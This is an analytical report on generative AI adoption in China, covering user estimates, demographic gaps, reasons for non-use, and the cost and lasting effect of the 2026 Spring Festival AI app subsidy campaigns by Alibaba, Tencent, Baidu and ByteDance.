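| Users implied by Microsoft, second half of 2025 | 159 million | About 62 million |
| Largest app alone | 172 million (Doubao, September 2025) | 72.9 million (ChatGPT, January 2026) |
| All standalone AI apps or assistants | 287 million (September 2025) | 83 to 137 million (December 2025) |

The app counts are evidence that Microsoft's estimates are too low in both countries. The overall Chinese count is 1.8 times Microsoft's figure, and the American count is between 1.3 and 2.2 times. Because the Chinese ratio falls within the American range, the counts can't show whether Microsoft underestimates use more in China than in the United States. The surveys are better evidence that it does, because they found a larger discrepancy in China.

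### AI inside other apps

Most Chinese people who encounter AI on their phones encounter it in an app they installed for another purpose. QuestMobile counted 706 million users of apps with built-in AI features in September 2025, compared with 287 million for standalone AI apps. Parameter reported a total of 729 million people across both kinds. At least 264 million people therefore used both, at most 23 million used only a standalone app, and the other 442 million used only apps with AI built in.

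Counting those 442 million people as AI users raises China's September adoption rate from 20 to 52 percent of the population, a bigger difference than any other choice in these figures makes.

Counts of standalone AI apps leave out people who use AI inside other apps, some of whom should be counted. A shopper who asks an assistant inside Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, to compare two coats is using AI as deliberately as someone who opens Doubao. So is someone who puts a question to an AI feature inside WeChat or Douyin.

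QuestMobile counted 729 million users in one month, while CNNIC estimated that 602 million people had used generative AI at any time in the second half of the year. Some of the extra 127 million may be second phones, but many are probably people who came across AI without asking for it and either did not notice it or did not think of themselves as using it.

A better measure would count only people who typed, spoke or pressed something to make a request. Ernie's figure is close to this. Baidu's main app has more than 700 million monthly users, according to Pekingnology, and about 200 million people a month clicked the Ernie button. So more than two-thirds of the app's users did not use Ernie, even though it was free and one tap away. This gives some support to Billman's view that demand is weak, although people may have ignored Ernie because they preferred Doubao.

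The counts also leave out people who run Qwen or DeepSeek on their own computers with a program such as LM Studio, which The Wire China mentions. Probably few people do this, since a free chatbot is easier to use and doesn't need a powerful computer.

Organisations that run the models themselves are likely to be a larger omission. A hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own servers might answer questions from thousands of patients through its own app, and DeepSeek's user count wouldn't include those patients. Model download figures can't be used to estimate the missing users, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and either could be outside China.

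## Why many people do not use AI apps

A lack of digital skills among older people probably explains a large part of the low AI use in China, though Billman, in The Wire China, attributes it to weak demand. At the end of 2025, more than half of the people in China who did not use generative AI were 50 or older, and 216 million people aged six and over were not online. Among non-users who were online, the most likely reason is that they saw no need for AI. Distrust seems to matter less than in the United States. Computing power and regulation limit what the apps can do more than how many people use them.

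There is little evidence on why many people don't use AI apps. CNNIC asks people why they stay offline, but it publishes no data on why internet users don't use AI.

### Use by age

Xinhua reported that people under 40 made up 74.6 percent of generative AI users in June 2025. By December their share had fallen to 69.7 percent, according to CNNIC, because older people were catching up. About 52 million of the users China gained in that half-year, or roughly 60 percent, were 40 or older.

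An age group's share of AI users depends partly on how large the group is. Dividing the number of AI users in each age group by the number of internet users in that group gives an adoption rate for people who are online.

| Age | Internet users | AI users | Share of internet users who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 204 million | 159 million | 78% |
| 20–29 | 144 million | 128 million | 89% |
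| 30–39 | 208 million | 132 million | 64% |
| 40–49 | 181 million | 91 million | 50% |
| 50–59 | 214 million | 61 million | 28% |
| 60 and over | 173 million | 31 million | 18% |

About 116 million people aged 60 and over were offline, and including them lowers the rate for that age group to 11 percent.

Age makes less difference in the United States. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, as do 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 percent of those 65 and over. China is therefore ahead among people in their twenties, close behind among those aged 30 to 49 (57 percent of Chinese internet users) and well behind among people over 50.

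The Chinese rates include users of any generative AI product and exclude people who are offline, which inflates them relative to the American rates. But this is true at every age, so it can't explain why AI use is higher in China than in the US among young people and lower among old people. If Chinese consumers in general had little interest in AI, use would be low among people in their twenties too.

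### Town and country

CNNIC does not publish separate figures for urban and rural AI users, but its data on internet access allow a rough estimate. A smaller share of rural people are online, so if internet users in both places had been equally likely to use AI, 46 percent of the urban population and 37 percent of the rural population would have used it. If AI use had instead followed digital skills, which are much stronger in cities, the rates would have been about 52 and 24 percent.

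The true gap is probably nearer the larger estimate, because rural China has more old people and fewer office jobs, and both tend to lower AI use.

### Education, work and income

In December 2025, 38.6 percent of AI users had at least a junior-college education, up slightly from 37.5 percent in June. Another 42.6 percent had a junior secondary education or less, but many of these were children still at school. CNNIC doesn't break down internet users by education, so these shares can't be converted into adoption rates.

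Its figures on occupation have the same limitation, but the differences are large enough to be informative. Students made up 30.1 percent of AI users. Another 29.0 percent, or about 175 million people, were company managers and staff, professionals and technicians, or employees of the Party, government and public institutions. Only 1.3 percent (about 8 million) were factory workers, and 2.3 percent (about 14 million) worked in farming, forestry or fishing. Some workers may have chosen another category, such as self-employed, but these are still small fractions of the country's factory and farm workforces.

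Students and office workers have obvious uses for a chatbot. In a mid-2025 survey of more than 8,500 school pupils, over 60 percent had used AI and 71 percent, presumably of those users, did homework with it, but fewer than one in five used it regularly (China Daily, 2026). Among adult AI users in China, 48 percent use it to write or edit emails, résumés or reports (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific*, 2026).

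Microsoft's researchers found that AI use rises with national income. Occupation may also help explain this pattern, since richer countries have more office jobs, as well as more computers and graduates. Income may matter much less among people who already have these advantages. In a 2026 S&P survey of online adults, 89 percent of respondents in China used AI, compared with 86 percent in India and 79 percent in South Korea, by far the richest of the three.

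Online surveys mostly reach people who are comfortable with technology. The 89 percent therefore suggests that nearly all such people in China now use AI, but it is not an estimate for the country as a whole.

### Lack of access or skill

Of the 740 million people aged six and over who did not use AI, 29 percent were offline. When CNNIC asked those people why they did not go online, most of their answers were about lacking the ability.

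| Reason for being offline | Share of offline people |
|---|---|
| Don't understand computers or the internet | 47.9% |
| Limited education, such as not knowing pinyin | 30.2% |
| No computer or other device | 19.5% |
| Too old or too young | 19.2% |
| No need or no interest | 14.0% |
| Physical difficulties | 7.8% |

Many people type Chinese using pinyin, the system for writing Chinese sounds in Roman letters. A chatbot that understands speech could spare people the typing, but those without a phone would first need someone to get them one and show them how to open the app.

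About 30 percent of internet users, or some 340 million people, could not find, download and install software even at a basic level. Some of them will have used AI anyway, on an app that a relative installed or inside one they already had. But the number is large compared with the 523 million internet users who had not used AI, so difficulty with apps could be keeping a substantial share of those non-users away.

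Digital skills follow the same age pattern as AI use. CNNIC found that 80.3 percent of internet users in their twenties were proficient in at least one of the digital skills it asked about, compared with 20.3 percent of those aged 60 and over. This doesn't prove that poor skills cause low AI use, because retired people also have no homework or office reports to write with AI.

### No perceived need

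Billman's explanation fits best for people who could easily use AI but don't see the point. *Consumers Report Varying Reasons For Not Using Generative AI* (Chee-Read, 2025) found that online adults worldwide who had heard of generative AI but never used it most often said they had had no reason to. The results for China could differ.

In October 2025, the communications firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries, including China, for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Those who used AI less than once a month could choose several reasons for this, which Edelman combined into three groups.

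| Reason for using AI rarely or never | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, including worries about personal data | 43% | 70% |
| Motivation and access | 40% | 55% |
| Intimidation by the technology | 15% | 12% |

These figures don't show whether low demand is the problem, because Edelman's second group combines people who feel no need for AI with people who have no opportunity to use it. Edelman also doesn't give the number of rare users in its Chinese sample. If there were 200, the margin of error would be about 7 points, too large to tell whether trust or motivation ranked first. The poll also left out people who are offline, who would have been more likely to mention difficulty with the technology.

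American non-users are more clearly uninterested. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 83 percent gave lack of interest as a reason, and 60 percent called it a major one. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. If weak demand means knowing about AI and not wanting it, it is also common in the United States, so it can't by itself explain a lag in Chinese use.

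Reporting from 2026 shows that having a specific use for AI matters. *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI* (Chan, 2026) describes around 50 people waiting outside a Beijing technology company for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent. One of them, a 41-year-old human resources manager, feared falling behind and hoped the agent would find and screen résumés for her. In Shanghai, a 64-year-old retiree asked Doubao and Kimi everyday questions and had joined an AI service that monitored his blood glucose. He had worked as an IT engineer, so he is hardly a typical retiree. The queue in Beijing suggests that even keen users can need help getting started.

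### Distrust

In Edelman's poll, 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. In China, 54 percent embraced the growing use of AI and 10 percent rejected it, while 17 percent of Americans embraced it and 49 percent rejected it. Yet Americans use AI at least as much as Chinese people do, so AI use can be high in a country where distrust is widespread.

Distrust is also a poor explanation for low use among older people in China. Trust was 88 percent among Chinese respondents aged 18 to 34 and 86 percent among those 55 and over, a far smaller gap than the one in use. But older people who answer online polls are probably more at ease with technology than others their age.

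The Chinese answers may also overstate trust. Of the Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85 percent also agreed that generative AI was being forced on them, compared with 48 percent of the Americans who trusted AI. Some Chinese respondents may hold both views, but others may tend to give high ratings to whatever the pollster asks. The 55-point gap in trust between the two countries is too wide for this tendency to explain fully.

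People who trust AI in general can still distrust it for a particular task. *The AI Divide*, a study presented in June 2026, draws on focus groups with 24 people from several Chinese cities who had little or no experience using AI for health questions. Most preferred a doctor they could see in person. One pointed out that a doctor can feel a pulse and examine a tongue. Others feared a wrong diagnosis, found AI's answers cold or worried that companies would leak their medical records.

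The same participants were generally optimistic about using AI for health questions in the near future. Their friends and relatives already used it, and hospital visits took time and money. A sample of 24 people can't represent China's non-users, but their caution seems easier to overcome than the lack of interest that Gottfried and colleagues found in the United States.

### Choice and regulation

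People in China can choose from many AI products, though few foreign ones. By the end of 2025, the internet regulator had registered 748 generative AI services. In the S&P Global Market Intelligence survey, four services besides Doubao and DeepSeek each reached at least a fifth of AI users.

The same survey offers some evidence against poor quality as a major cause. Few respondents had tried AI and stopped. Most non-users had never tried it, so a bad experience can't have put them off, although they may have heard bad things about it.

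China does not allow ChatGPT, Gemini and other global services. *Between Regulation and Accessibility (2025)*, an interview study of Chinese university students, found that their access to these services was inconsistent or depended on outside help. All of the students had used domestic tools, so the restrictions affected which AI they used but did not stop them from using AI. China Daily (2025) cites a CNNIC finding that more than 90 percent of users choose domestic models first. That may reflect real satisfaction, but it is weak evidence of how Chinese products would fare if American ones were easy to get.

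Political controls also make the domestic products less useful for some purposes. HRIC, an advocacy group for human rights in China, reports in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that the Kimi K3 model avoided questions about Xi Jinping, the Communist Party and the events of June 4, 1989 in a test. A student of modern history would notice this quickly, but most everyday use is for things like recipes and cover letters, where it might never come up. An analyst quoted by Chan also expects China's internet filtering to have only a limited effect on AI use, because companies already build and test their products within it.

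Registration can affect when a product reaches the public. The regulator registered the first seven generative AI services that run directly on phones in July 2026 and three more in September, according to *7亿用户之后* by the reporters 吕 and 叶 (2026), so these services were still new months after the holiday campaigns. But people could already use chatbots over the internet, so the timing of these registrations limited access to on-device services, not to AI as a whole.

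### Computing power

A chip shortage could keep people from using AI if it made the apps slow, unreliable or expensive. The Wire China notes that the United States has three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, and it calls China's lack of hardware a major challenge. The experts quoted by The Wire China and Chan are mainly concerned with developing models and paying for them, and they give no example of a consumer app turning people away.

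China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* by the CCTV reporter 张 (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The number of generative AI users rose by about 36 percent in the same period, so capacity per user roughly doubled. There could still be a shortage, because businesses and model developers need the same capacity and people were also using AI more. China's daily token use had already grown more than 300-fold in the 18 months to June 2025, according to CNNIC.

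Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent billions of yuan attracting people to their apps. This is better evidence, because they would have had little reason to do so if the apps couldn't serve those people. The users Chan interviewed also described AI as quick and cheap. A college student in Macao used it to build a working company website in ten minutes for less than 5 yuan.

Computing costs could still limit use indirectly. In S&P's survey, 24 percent of Chinese AI users paid for a tool, compared with 34 percent in South Korea and 44 percent in India. A company that earns little from its users has reason to restrict expensive functions, such as video generation or long agent tasks, which might otherwise persuade some non-users to start.

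### What a cash gift could change

Most of the non-users S&P surveyed had never tried AI, and a gift can give people a reason to try it for the first time. Gifts can also reach many non-users. About 1.02 billion people in China used online payment at the end of 2025, and 109 million internet users did not. Even if none of those 109 million had used AI, at least 414 million people who used online payment had not used AI either.

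The holiday may help people who lack the skills to set up an AI app. Nearly 30 percent of internet users could not link a bank card and make a payment in an app even at a basic level, yet 90 percent used online payment, so many people must have someone else set it up for them. A grandchild home for the New Year could install a chatbot in the same way, and a red packet gives the family a reason to do it then.

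Subsidies are much less effective for people who are offline. When CNNIC asked what would get them online, 18.7 percent chose lower internet charges, while 23.3 percent chose easier contact with family and 19.3 percent chose devices that were easy to use. People without a device can't receive payments inside an app, and those payments don't help people who can't type in pinyin.

The Spring Festival subsidies would not reassure a patient who fears that an app will leak her medical records. She might become more suspicious if the app asked for payment details. The subsidies also would not change the political limits on answers, the absence of American products or the supply of chips.

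Whether a gift can create a sense of need depends on what people do to earn it. Someone who orders a free milk tea through Qwen is doing something she could probably already do in a delivery app. Ordering the tea doesn't show her that Qwen could also explain a blood test or help her write a complaint to her landlord, uses that might bring her back without another gift.

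## What the holiday subsidies achieved

The subsidies drew many users to the apps within days, but much of the increase did not last. Qwen's monthly users more than quadrupled between January and February, then fell by almost half by July. Yuanbao's daily use fell almost to its starting level. Doubao kept growing long after its gifts ended, so the gifts can explain only part of its growth. Most people who came for the offers had probably used AI before, often in another app.

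The campaigns resemble a natural experiment, in which researchers study a change they did not arrange. Four companies made different offers at about the same time, and outside firms counted their users before and after. But there was no control group, because the offers were open to people across the country. If Alibaba had withheld its vouchers in a few randomly chosen cities, comparing those cities with the rest would have shown what the vouchers did. Without such a comparison, the best evidence comes from the timing of each rise in users and from apps that ran no giveaways, such as DeepSeek.

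### What each company paid for

The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated total spending at more than 8 billion yuan, according to a summary of its review in Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026). Pekingnology describes what users had to do to collect the money, and the Wallstreetcn article gives further terms.

| App | Dates in 2026 | What the user had to do | What the user received | Cost in yuan |
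|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | February 1 to 17 or 23 (sources differ) | Enter prize draws, with extra entries for AI tasks | Cash red packets of up to about 10,000 yuan | 1 billion |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | February 6 to March 3, after extensions | Update the app and place an order in the chat | Vouchers worth 25 yuan each | 3 billion announced, over 5 billion estimated |
| Ernie (Baidu) | January 26 to March 12 | Use functions such as photo search and video creation | Cash red packets | 500 million |
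| Doubao (ByteDance) | February 13 to 16 | Log in and enter prize draws | A chance of up to 8,888 yuan or a device | Over 1.5 billion estimated |

Tencent's offer was mostly a lottery. Users could earn extra entries by, for example, asking Yuanbao to estimate the calories in a New Year feast or check a health rumour forwarded by an older relative. Tencent counted 3.6 billion entries and more than 1 billion completed tasks. If it paid out the whole 1 billion yuan, the average entry was worth about 0.28 yuan, so the attraction must have been the chance of a big prize. Links to the draw spread through WeChat groups so fast that on February 4 WeChat, which Tencent also owns, stopped them from opening directly. Yuanbao then switched to passwords that people could pass on.

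Alibaba gave every user who updated Qwen a voucher, which more than 300,000 tea and coffee outlets accepted. Customers had to order in Qwen's chat box. Anyone who recruited a new user received another voucher, as did the recruit, up to 21 vouchers, or 525 yuan, per person. With a voucher, a cup of milk tea could cost as little as 0.01 yuan, according to The Star. Vouchers also covered groceries, cinema tickets, flights and hotels.

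ByteDance promoted Doubao during the Spring Festival Gala, which had an average audience of about 325 million. Viewers could use Doubao to make a festive avatar or a video greeting and enter draws for cash and 100,000 devices. Morgan Stanley valued the devices at about 1.5 billion yuan, or about 15,000 yuan each, which seems high because the prizes included smart speakers as well as robots.

These offers differ in whether the company paid users for installing an app or for completing a task. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind Alipay, came closest to paying for installations, with cash for new users of its health app, Afu. WeChat Pay's red packets worked similarly in 2014, but they led users to link a bank card, which made every later payment easier. Installing a chatbot saves users very little effort the next time, and they can soon forget the app.

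Paying people to complete a task ensures that they use the product at least once, but it can cost much more than a fixed prize pool. Tencent's and ByteDance's pools stayed the same size however many people entered, while Alibaba owed a discount on every order. That is how Alibaba could have spent 5 billion yuan on a budget of 3 billion.

### Users and orders in February

Qwen grew fastest. On February 6, the day its vouchers became available, its daily users jumped from 7 million to 58 million, according to Reuters figures in Pekingnology. The number reached 73.5 million the next day.

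The table gives QuestMobile's daily counts. Qwen's January figure comes from *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026), a report by the Japanese bank Nomura (野村). The September figures come from 杨 (2026), *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, and the rest from Wallstreetcn's summary.

| App | Before its main offer | Holiday peak | September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 84 million (February 10) | 144.5 million (February 16) | 181 million |
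| Qwen | 5.7 million (January) | 73.5 million (February 7) | 29 million |
| Yuanbao | 7 million (January) | 40.5 million (February 16) | Not given |
| Ernie's separate app | 0.63 million (early 2026 average) | 0.83 million (week of peak not given) | Not given |

Morgan Stanley started from a higher figure for Qwen, about 17 million daily users. But its review also lists 17 million as Qwen's average *weekly* users earlier in the year, and both figures could be typical only if everyone who used the app in a given week opened it every day. Nomura's 5.7 million is more believable for an ordinary January day.

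The tracker AICPB recorded a much smaller surge for Qwen, with a peak of 30 million daily users, according to Pan and Goh of Reuters. It recorded a rise from 20 million to 50 million for Yuanbao, and Tencent also claimed more than 50 million. The trackers show the same direction of change but different numbers of users, so any estimate of cost per user is also uncertain.

According to QuestMobile, only about a quarter of the people who opened Qwen on each of the first two days took part in the offer: 14.8 million of 58.5 million on February 6 and 19.7 million of 73.5 million on February 7. Some of the others may have saved their vouchers for later or given up when the app crashed.

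Customers placed about 120 million orders through Alibaba's Qwen from February 6 to 12 and about 80 million more by February 23. The daily average fell from about 17 million to about 7 million while vouchers were still valid. The total included 102 million drinks, so at least 98 million orders were for something else.

More than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features between February 6 and 17, according to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). Dividing 200 million orders among them gives about 1.5 each, so most buyers must have ordered only once or twice, although each person could get up to 21 vouchers. Ant Group's AI payment service shows a similar pattern. It passed 100 million users during the holiday and handled just over 120 million transactions in February, according to China Daily's *AI-supported services score big in holiday season*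 (2026).

Some of the companies' other claims are less informative. Cinema ticket bookings through Qwen rose 372-fold, mainly because almost nobody had booked that way before. Baidu announced on February 10 that its Ernie assistant's monthly users had quadrupled since the campaign began. Quadrupling the roughly 200 million users reported before the holiday would give about 800 million, more than the 700 million-plus people who use the Baidu app, so Baidu must have started from a lower number or measured something else.

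Average time per user fell as the apps gained users. Qwen's users averaged 6.3 minutes a day before the offer and 3 minutes in the week of February 16 to 22, while Doubao's average fell only from 10.2 to 8.7 minutes. Newcomers could have lowered Qwen's average even if existing users stayed just as active. For example, if 6 million regulars kept spending 6.3 minutes a day and 30 million newcomers spent 2.3 minutes, the average would be about 3. Few newcomers can have spent long exploring what else Qwen could do.

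### Tea shops and couriers

Alibaba's offer had people try its app by ordering drinks, which shops then had to make. Customers ordered 1 million drinks within three hours, 5 million within five and 10 million within nine. The app crashed, and Alibaba briefly stopped issuing vouchers. The orders also caused chaos in some takeout shops, according to Michigan Public (2026), which relied on videos and accounts posted online.

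Popular shops probably had a much heavier load than average, because customers favour well-known chains close to home or work. Spread evenly across 300,000 outlets, 10 million orders in nine hours is about 33 per shop. In the busiest two hours, when customers placed 4 million orders, the average was about seven per shop per hour. But if a tenth of the outlets received half of those 4 million orders, each had to make a drink about every two minutes for Qwen's customers, in addition to its normal trade.

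Couriers had extra work for the same reason, though the amount is hard to estimate because some customers collected their own drinks and others would have ordered one anyway through a normal delivery app. If half of the first week's orders were deliveries and half of those would not otherwise have been made, couriers made about 4 million extra trips a day. Alibaba's extensions of the offer probably eased the pressure on shops and couriers, because people no longer had to use a voucher within the first week.

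### After the vouchers ended

Daily use of all three large apps fell after the holiday peak. Yuanbao lost the most, almost its entire gain, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). Doubao fell from its peak but stayed above its earlier level. Qwen held up best at first. AICPB counted 22 million daily Qwen users on February 21, about three-quarters of AICPB's peak figure for the app, but people still had vouchers to spend then. Michigan Public interviewed a delivery driver, Li Hao, who drank Qwen's free milk tea and then went back to Doubao.

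The tracker Xsignal has the longest published series for Qwen, reported in two Beijing News articles by 杜 and 罗. Its figures run higher than QuestMobile's because they also cover websites, at least for Doubao.

| Monthly users | January | February | March to May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | About 330 million | Not given | About 500 million | 528 million | 529 million |
| Qwen | 72 million | 322 million | 170–190 million | 207 million | 177 million |
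| Yuanbao | Not given | About 130 million | Not given | 79 million | Not given |

Qwen's July total was 105 million above January's, equal to 42 percent of the 250 million it gained in February. In June the share was 54 percent, so the result depends a good deal on the month chosen.

QuestMobile's figures show much the same pattern. Sinolytics (2026), a consultancy, reports that in March Doubao had about twice as many monthly users as the second-largest app, while Qwen had grown fastest since January. 杨 reports that between May and September Doubao grew to 419 million users while Qwen fell to 158 million.

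The choice of comparison matters even more for daily users. Qwen had about 23 million more of them on September 30 than in January, a third of the gain it had made by its peak on February 7. Measured against its February average, which Nomura's report puts at 38 million daily users, Qwen had kept about 70 percent of its gain.

Most people who kept Qwen use it lightly. On September 30, 18 percent of its monthly users opened it, compared with 43 percent of Doubao's. If that day was typical, the average Qwen user opened the app on five or six days in the month and the average Doubao user on thirteen. DeepSeek gave away nothing in February, yet its users opened it 65.9 times on average in September, according to 每日经济新闻, and spent 136.7 minutes on it, slightly more than Doubao's users did on Doubao. Yuanbao's users opened it 38.7 times, also more often than Qwen's users opened Qwen, though the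 Yuanbao users who remained may have been the keenest.

These figures compare total users, so they don't measure retention, the share of new users who still use an app after a set time. Qwen's 177 million users in July could include people who first installed it in May, and many who joined in February could have left for good. The totals also don't show whether people would still order drinks through AI at full price, a question that Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee under the industry ministry, raised in The Star before the holiday. Someone who now asks Qwen for recipes still counts as a user, even if she never bought another tea through it.

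### What Alibaba paid for each user

Morgan Stanley estimated Alibaba's voucher bill at 5 billion yuan by multiplying 200 million orders by 25 yuan. This assumes that every order used the full value of a voucher, but many drinks cost less than 25 yuan, and a discount can't exceed the price. If the average discount was 15 yuan, the bill was 3 billion yuan, the amount Alibaba had announced. The true figure is probably between the two, excluding advertising and computing costs.

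The calculation below divides both amounts by Qwen's gains since January. It assumes that Alibaba paid the full cost without contributions from the shops, and that Qwen would have stayed at its January size without the campaign. The monthly figures come from Xsignal and the daily figure comes from QuestMobile.

| Users counted | Number | Cost each if Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan | Cost each if it spent 5 billion yuan |
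|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users gained by February | 250 million | 12 yuan | 20 yuan |
| Monthly users kept in July | 105 million | 29 yuan | 48 yuan |
| Daily users kept on September 30 | About 23 million | About 130 yuan | About 215 yuan |

The subsidies cost 12 to 20 yuan per monthly user gained, but roughly ten times as much per person using the app on a given day months later.

The table's weakest assumption is that Qwen would have stopped growing without the campaign. It was already growing fast before the holiday. If it had gained another 15 million users a month, well below its pace that winter, it would have reached 162 million in July anyway. Alibaba's vouchers would then account for only 15 million of the users Qwen kept, at a cost of 200 to 333 yuan per user. But a new app's growth often slows after launch, and if Qwen's had slowed, the table would be closer to the truth.

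The calculation leaves out any profit from the orders. A customer who bought groceries with her voucher may have added other items at full price, and Alibaba owns the shopping and travel services that received the orders. The calculation also leaves out what Alibaba learned about how people phrase requests and where its ordering system failed.

### Other possible causes

The best evidence that the vouchers caused Qwen's surge is its timing. Qwen's daily users rose roughly eightfold on the Friday the offer opened, nine days before the public holiday began. Extra leisure time therefore can't explain the rise, and a steady trend wouldn't produce such a sudden jump. Alibaba also released a new model, Qwen3.5-Plus, during the campaign, but a free drink is a far more likely reason for tens of millions of people to open the app on the same day.

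Doubao's peak is harder to attribute to a single cause. Its computing load was highest just after a host of the gala invited viewers to take part, according to Caixin Global (2026). The invitation clearly worked, but it combined exposure on the country's most-watched programme with the chance of a prize, so we can't tell how many people would have made an avatar without the prizes. ByteDance also launched its video model Seedance 2.0 and an upgraded Doubao in the days before the show. Asia Society's *China 5* notes that Seedance spread quickly on social media because its videos looked so realistic. Some people may have opened Doubao just to try Seedance.

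Doubao was also growing before the campaigns, from about 155 million weekly users in December to an average of 179 million in early 2026. By the end of September, seven months after its robot giveaway ended, it had more daily users than on the night of the gala. The campaign may have made that growth happen sooner, but it is unlikely to have caused most of it.

Holiday leisure looks like a weak explanation for the surge. The Asia Society points out that hundreds of millions of people spend long hours on their phones during the Spring Festival. If that had caused the surge, every AI app should have benefited. DeepSeek gave out no red packets, and its best month in the first half of 2026 was April, when it released a preview of its V4 model. Baidu promoted Ernie's separate app during the holiday, but the app's peak was only about 200,000 daily users above its average. DeepSeek is an imperfect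 control, because its rivals' gifts may have drawn away people who would otherwise have used it over the holiday.

New models can attract users without subsidies, as DeepSeek's did in early 2025. In July 2026, Kimi's monthly users rose by 62 percent to 42 million after Moonshot released its K3 model, according to 杜 and 罗. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

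A good new model, like a free drink, gives people a reason to try an app but doesn't guarantee that they will return. DeepSeek's monthly users fell by 16 percent in July, back to about their level at the start of the year.

DianDian, a tracker that sells marketing data, attributes the mid-February peak in traffic entirely to the companies' promotions. Its analysis doesn't separate the effect of cash from that of television or new products. The conclusion is nearly right for Qwen, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish it for Doubao.

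### New to AI or new to the app

Qwen's tea offer drew few daily users away from Doubao. Doubao's daily users fell from about 81 million on February 6 to 78.7 million on February 7, while Qwen gained more than 60 million. By February 10, Doubao had 84 million. Most of Qwen's new users therefore either used both apps or had not been using Doubao daily.

Using more than one AI app has become common. QuestMobile's September user counts for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek add up to 700 million, but it found only 546 million users across all standalone AI apps. At least 154 million of the 700 million are therefore repeat counts of the same people. A year earlier, when Yuanbao was in the top three instead of Qwen, the minimum was 63 million.

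The standalone market grew unusually fast around the holiday. It gained an average of 16 million users a month from September to December 2025, 33 million a month from December to May, and 12 million a month from May to September. If the September to December pace had continued, the market would have had about 415 million users in May instead of 499 million. The difference of 84 million is a rough upper limit on how many people the campaigns, the gala and the new models together brought to these apps and kept as monthly users until May.

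Most of those people may already have used AI. Many people who had tried a standalone AI app in late 2025 did not open one every month. If these occasional users began opening Doubao every month, they would add to QuestMobile's total even though they had already tried AI. So would people who had previously used AI only inside a shopping app.

CNNIC's totals show little sign of a holiday wave of first-time users. The number of generative AI users grew by 87 million in the second half of 2025 and by about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The survey covers the previous six months, so a person who used AI only to order a free tea in February should still count in June. If the campaigns had introduced even 50 million people to AI on top of the existing trend, the gain should have been nearer 140 million. However, CNNIC gave the June total only as "over 700 million", and a person who typed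 a tea order into Qwen might not tell an interviewer that they had used generative AI. Microsoft's estimate was also almost flat in the quarter that included the holiday, but it misses most activity on phones.

Alibaba and Tencent emphasised that they had reached people beyond the big cities. Nearly half of Qwen's orders came from counties and rural areas, and 49 percent of those who took part in Yuanbao's draw were in third-tier cities or smaller places. Neither company published how many of its users lived in those places in January, which makes it hard to tell how much the subsidies widened their reach. More than 4 million people aged 60 and over placed an order through Qwen. By CNNIC's figures, about 142 million internet users of that age had not used AI by the end of 2025. Even if every older customer was a first-time user, the offer reached less than 3 percent of that group.

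More people used standalone AI apps after the holiday than a year earlier, and they used them more intensively. 杨 reports that the average user opened them 88.2 times in September 2026, 59 percent more than in September 2025, though the average for the third quarter was lower than for the second. Analysys, another research firm, counted 577 million monthly users of AI apps after a dip in June, more than half of China's mobile internet users, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*. A one-off gift in February is a poor explanation for use that was still rising in late summer.

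Research firms could determine how many of Qwen's new users were new to AI, because their panels record each phone's app use over time. QuestMobile would need to check whether panel members who first opened Qwen on February 6 or 7 had used any AI app in the previous six months, and which apps they opened in March, June and September. Sacra's *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win* cites an earlier QuestMobile finding of this kind, that about 40 percent of the people who left DeepSeek went to Doubao. Alibaba could also compare customers who ordered once during the offer with those who ordered several times, and count how many in each group ordered in April, when they had to pay for it themselves.

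## Whether the campaigns served state policy

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had enough commercial reasons to pay for the 2026 campaigns without government prompting. The State Council had encouraged the kind of product they were promoting, but no known document shows an official asking them to give money away. The market regulator told them to rein in their promotions while the giveaways were still running.

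Internal budget papers could show why the companies spent the money, if they recorded whether managers expected a profit or were responding to an official request. User numbers can't show this. Without the budget papers, the best evidence is whether the same companies had spent this way before AI Plus existed, and what they did when profit and policy conflicted.

### What the companies wanted

Alibaba wanted people to begin their shopping in Qwen. In Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, describes the company's aim as a new "everything app". The owner of such an app can influence which shops customers see first, and sellers need the owner's cooperation to reach those customers. In China Daily's *Tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival campaign*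 (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University calls an AI agent built into a phone's operating system "the new gatekeeper of user access".

Alibaba's later decisions fit this aim. It planned to connect all its consumer services to Qwen by mid-2026, according to the Asia Society. In March, Alibaba (2026) told investors that the services connected so far had brought in "significant new users and transactions". In May, it reported that it had fully integrated e-commerce into the app.

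Tencent's campaign was defensive, according to Dao Insights' *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty*. If people got used to asking Doubao or Qwen for help, they might spend less time in WeChat. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, played down this danger on the March 2026 earnings call, arguing that chatbots compete mainly with search apps and that people will still need WeChat to reach one another. If he is right, Baidu had the most to lose, because search is its main product.

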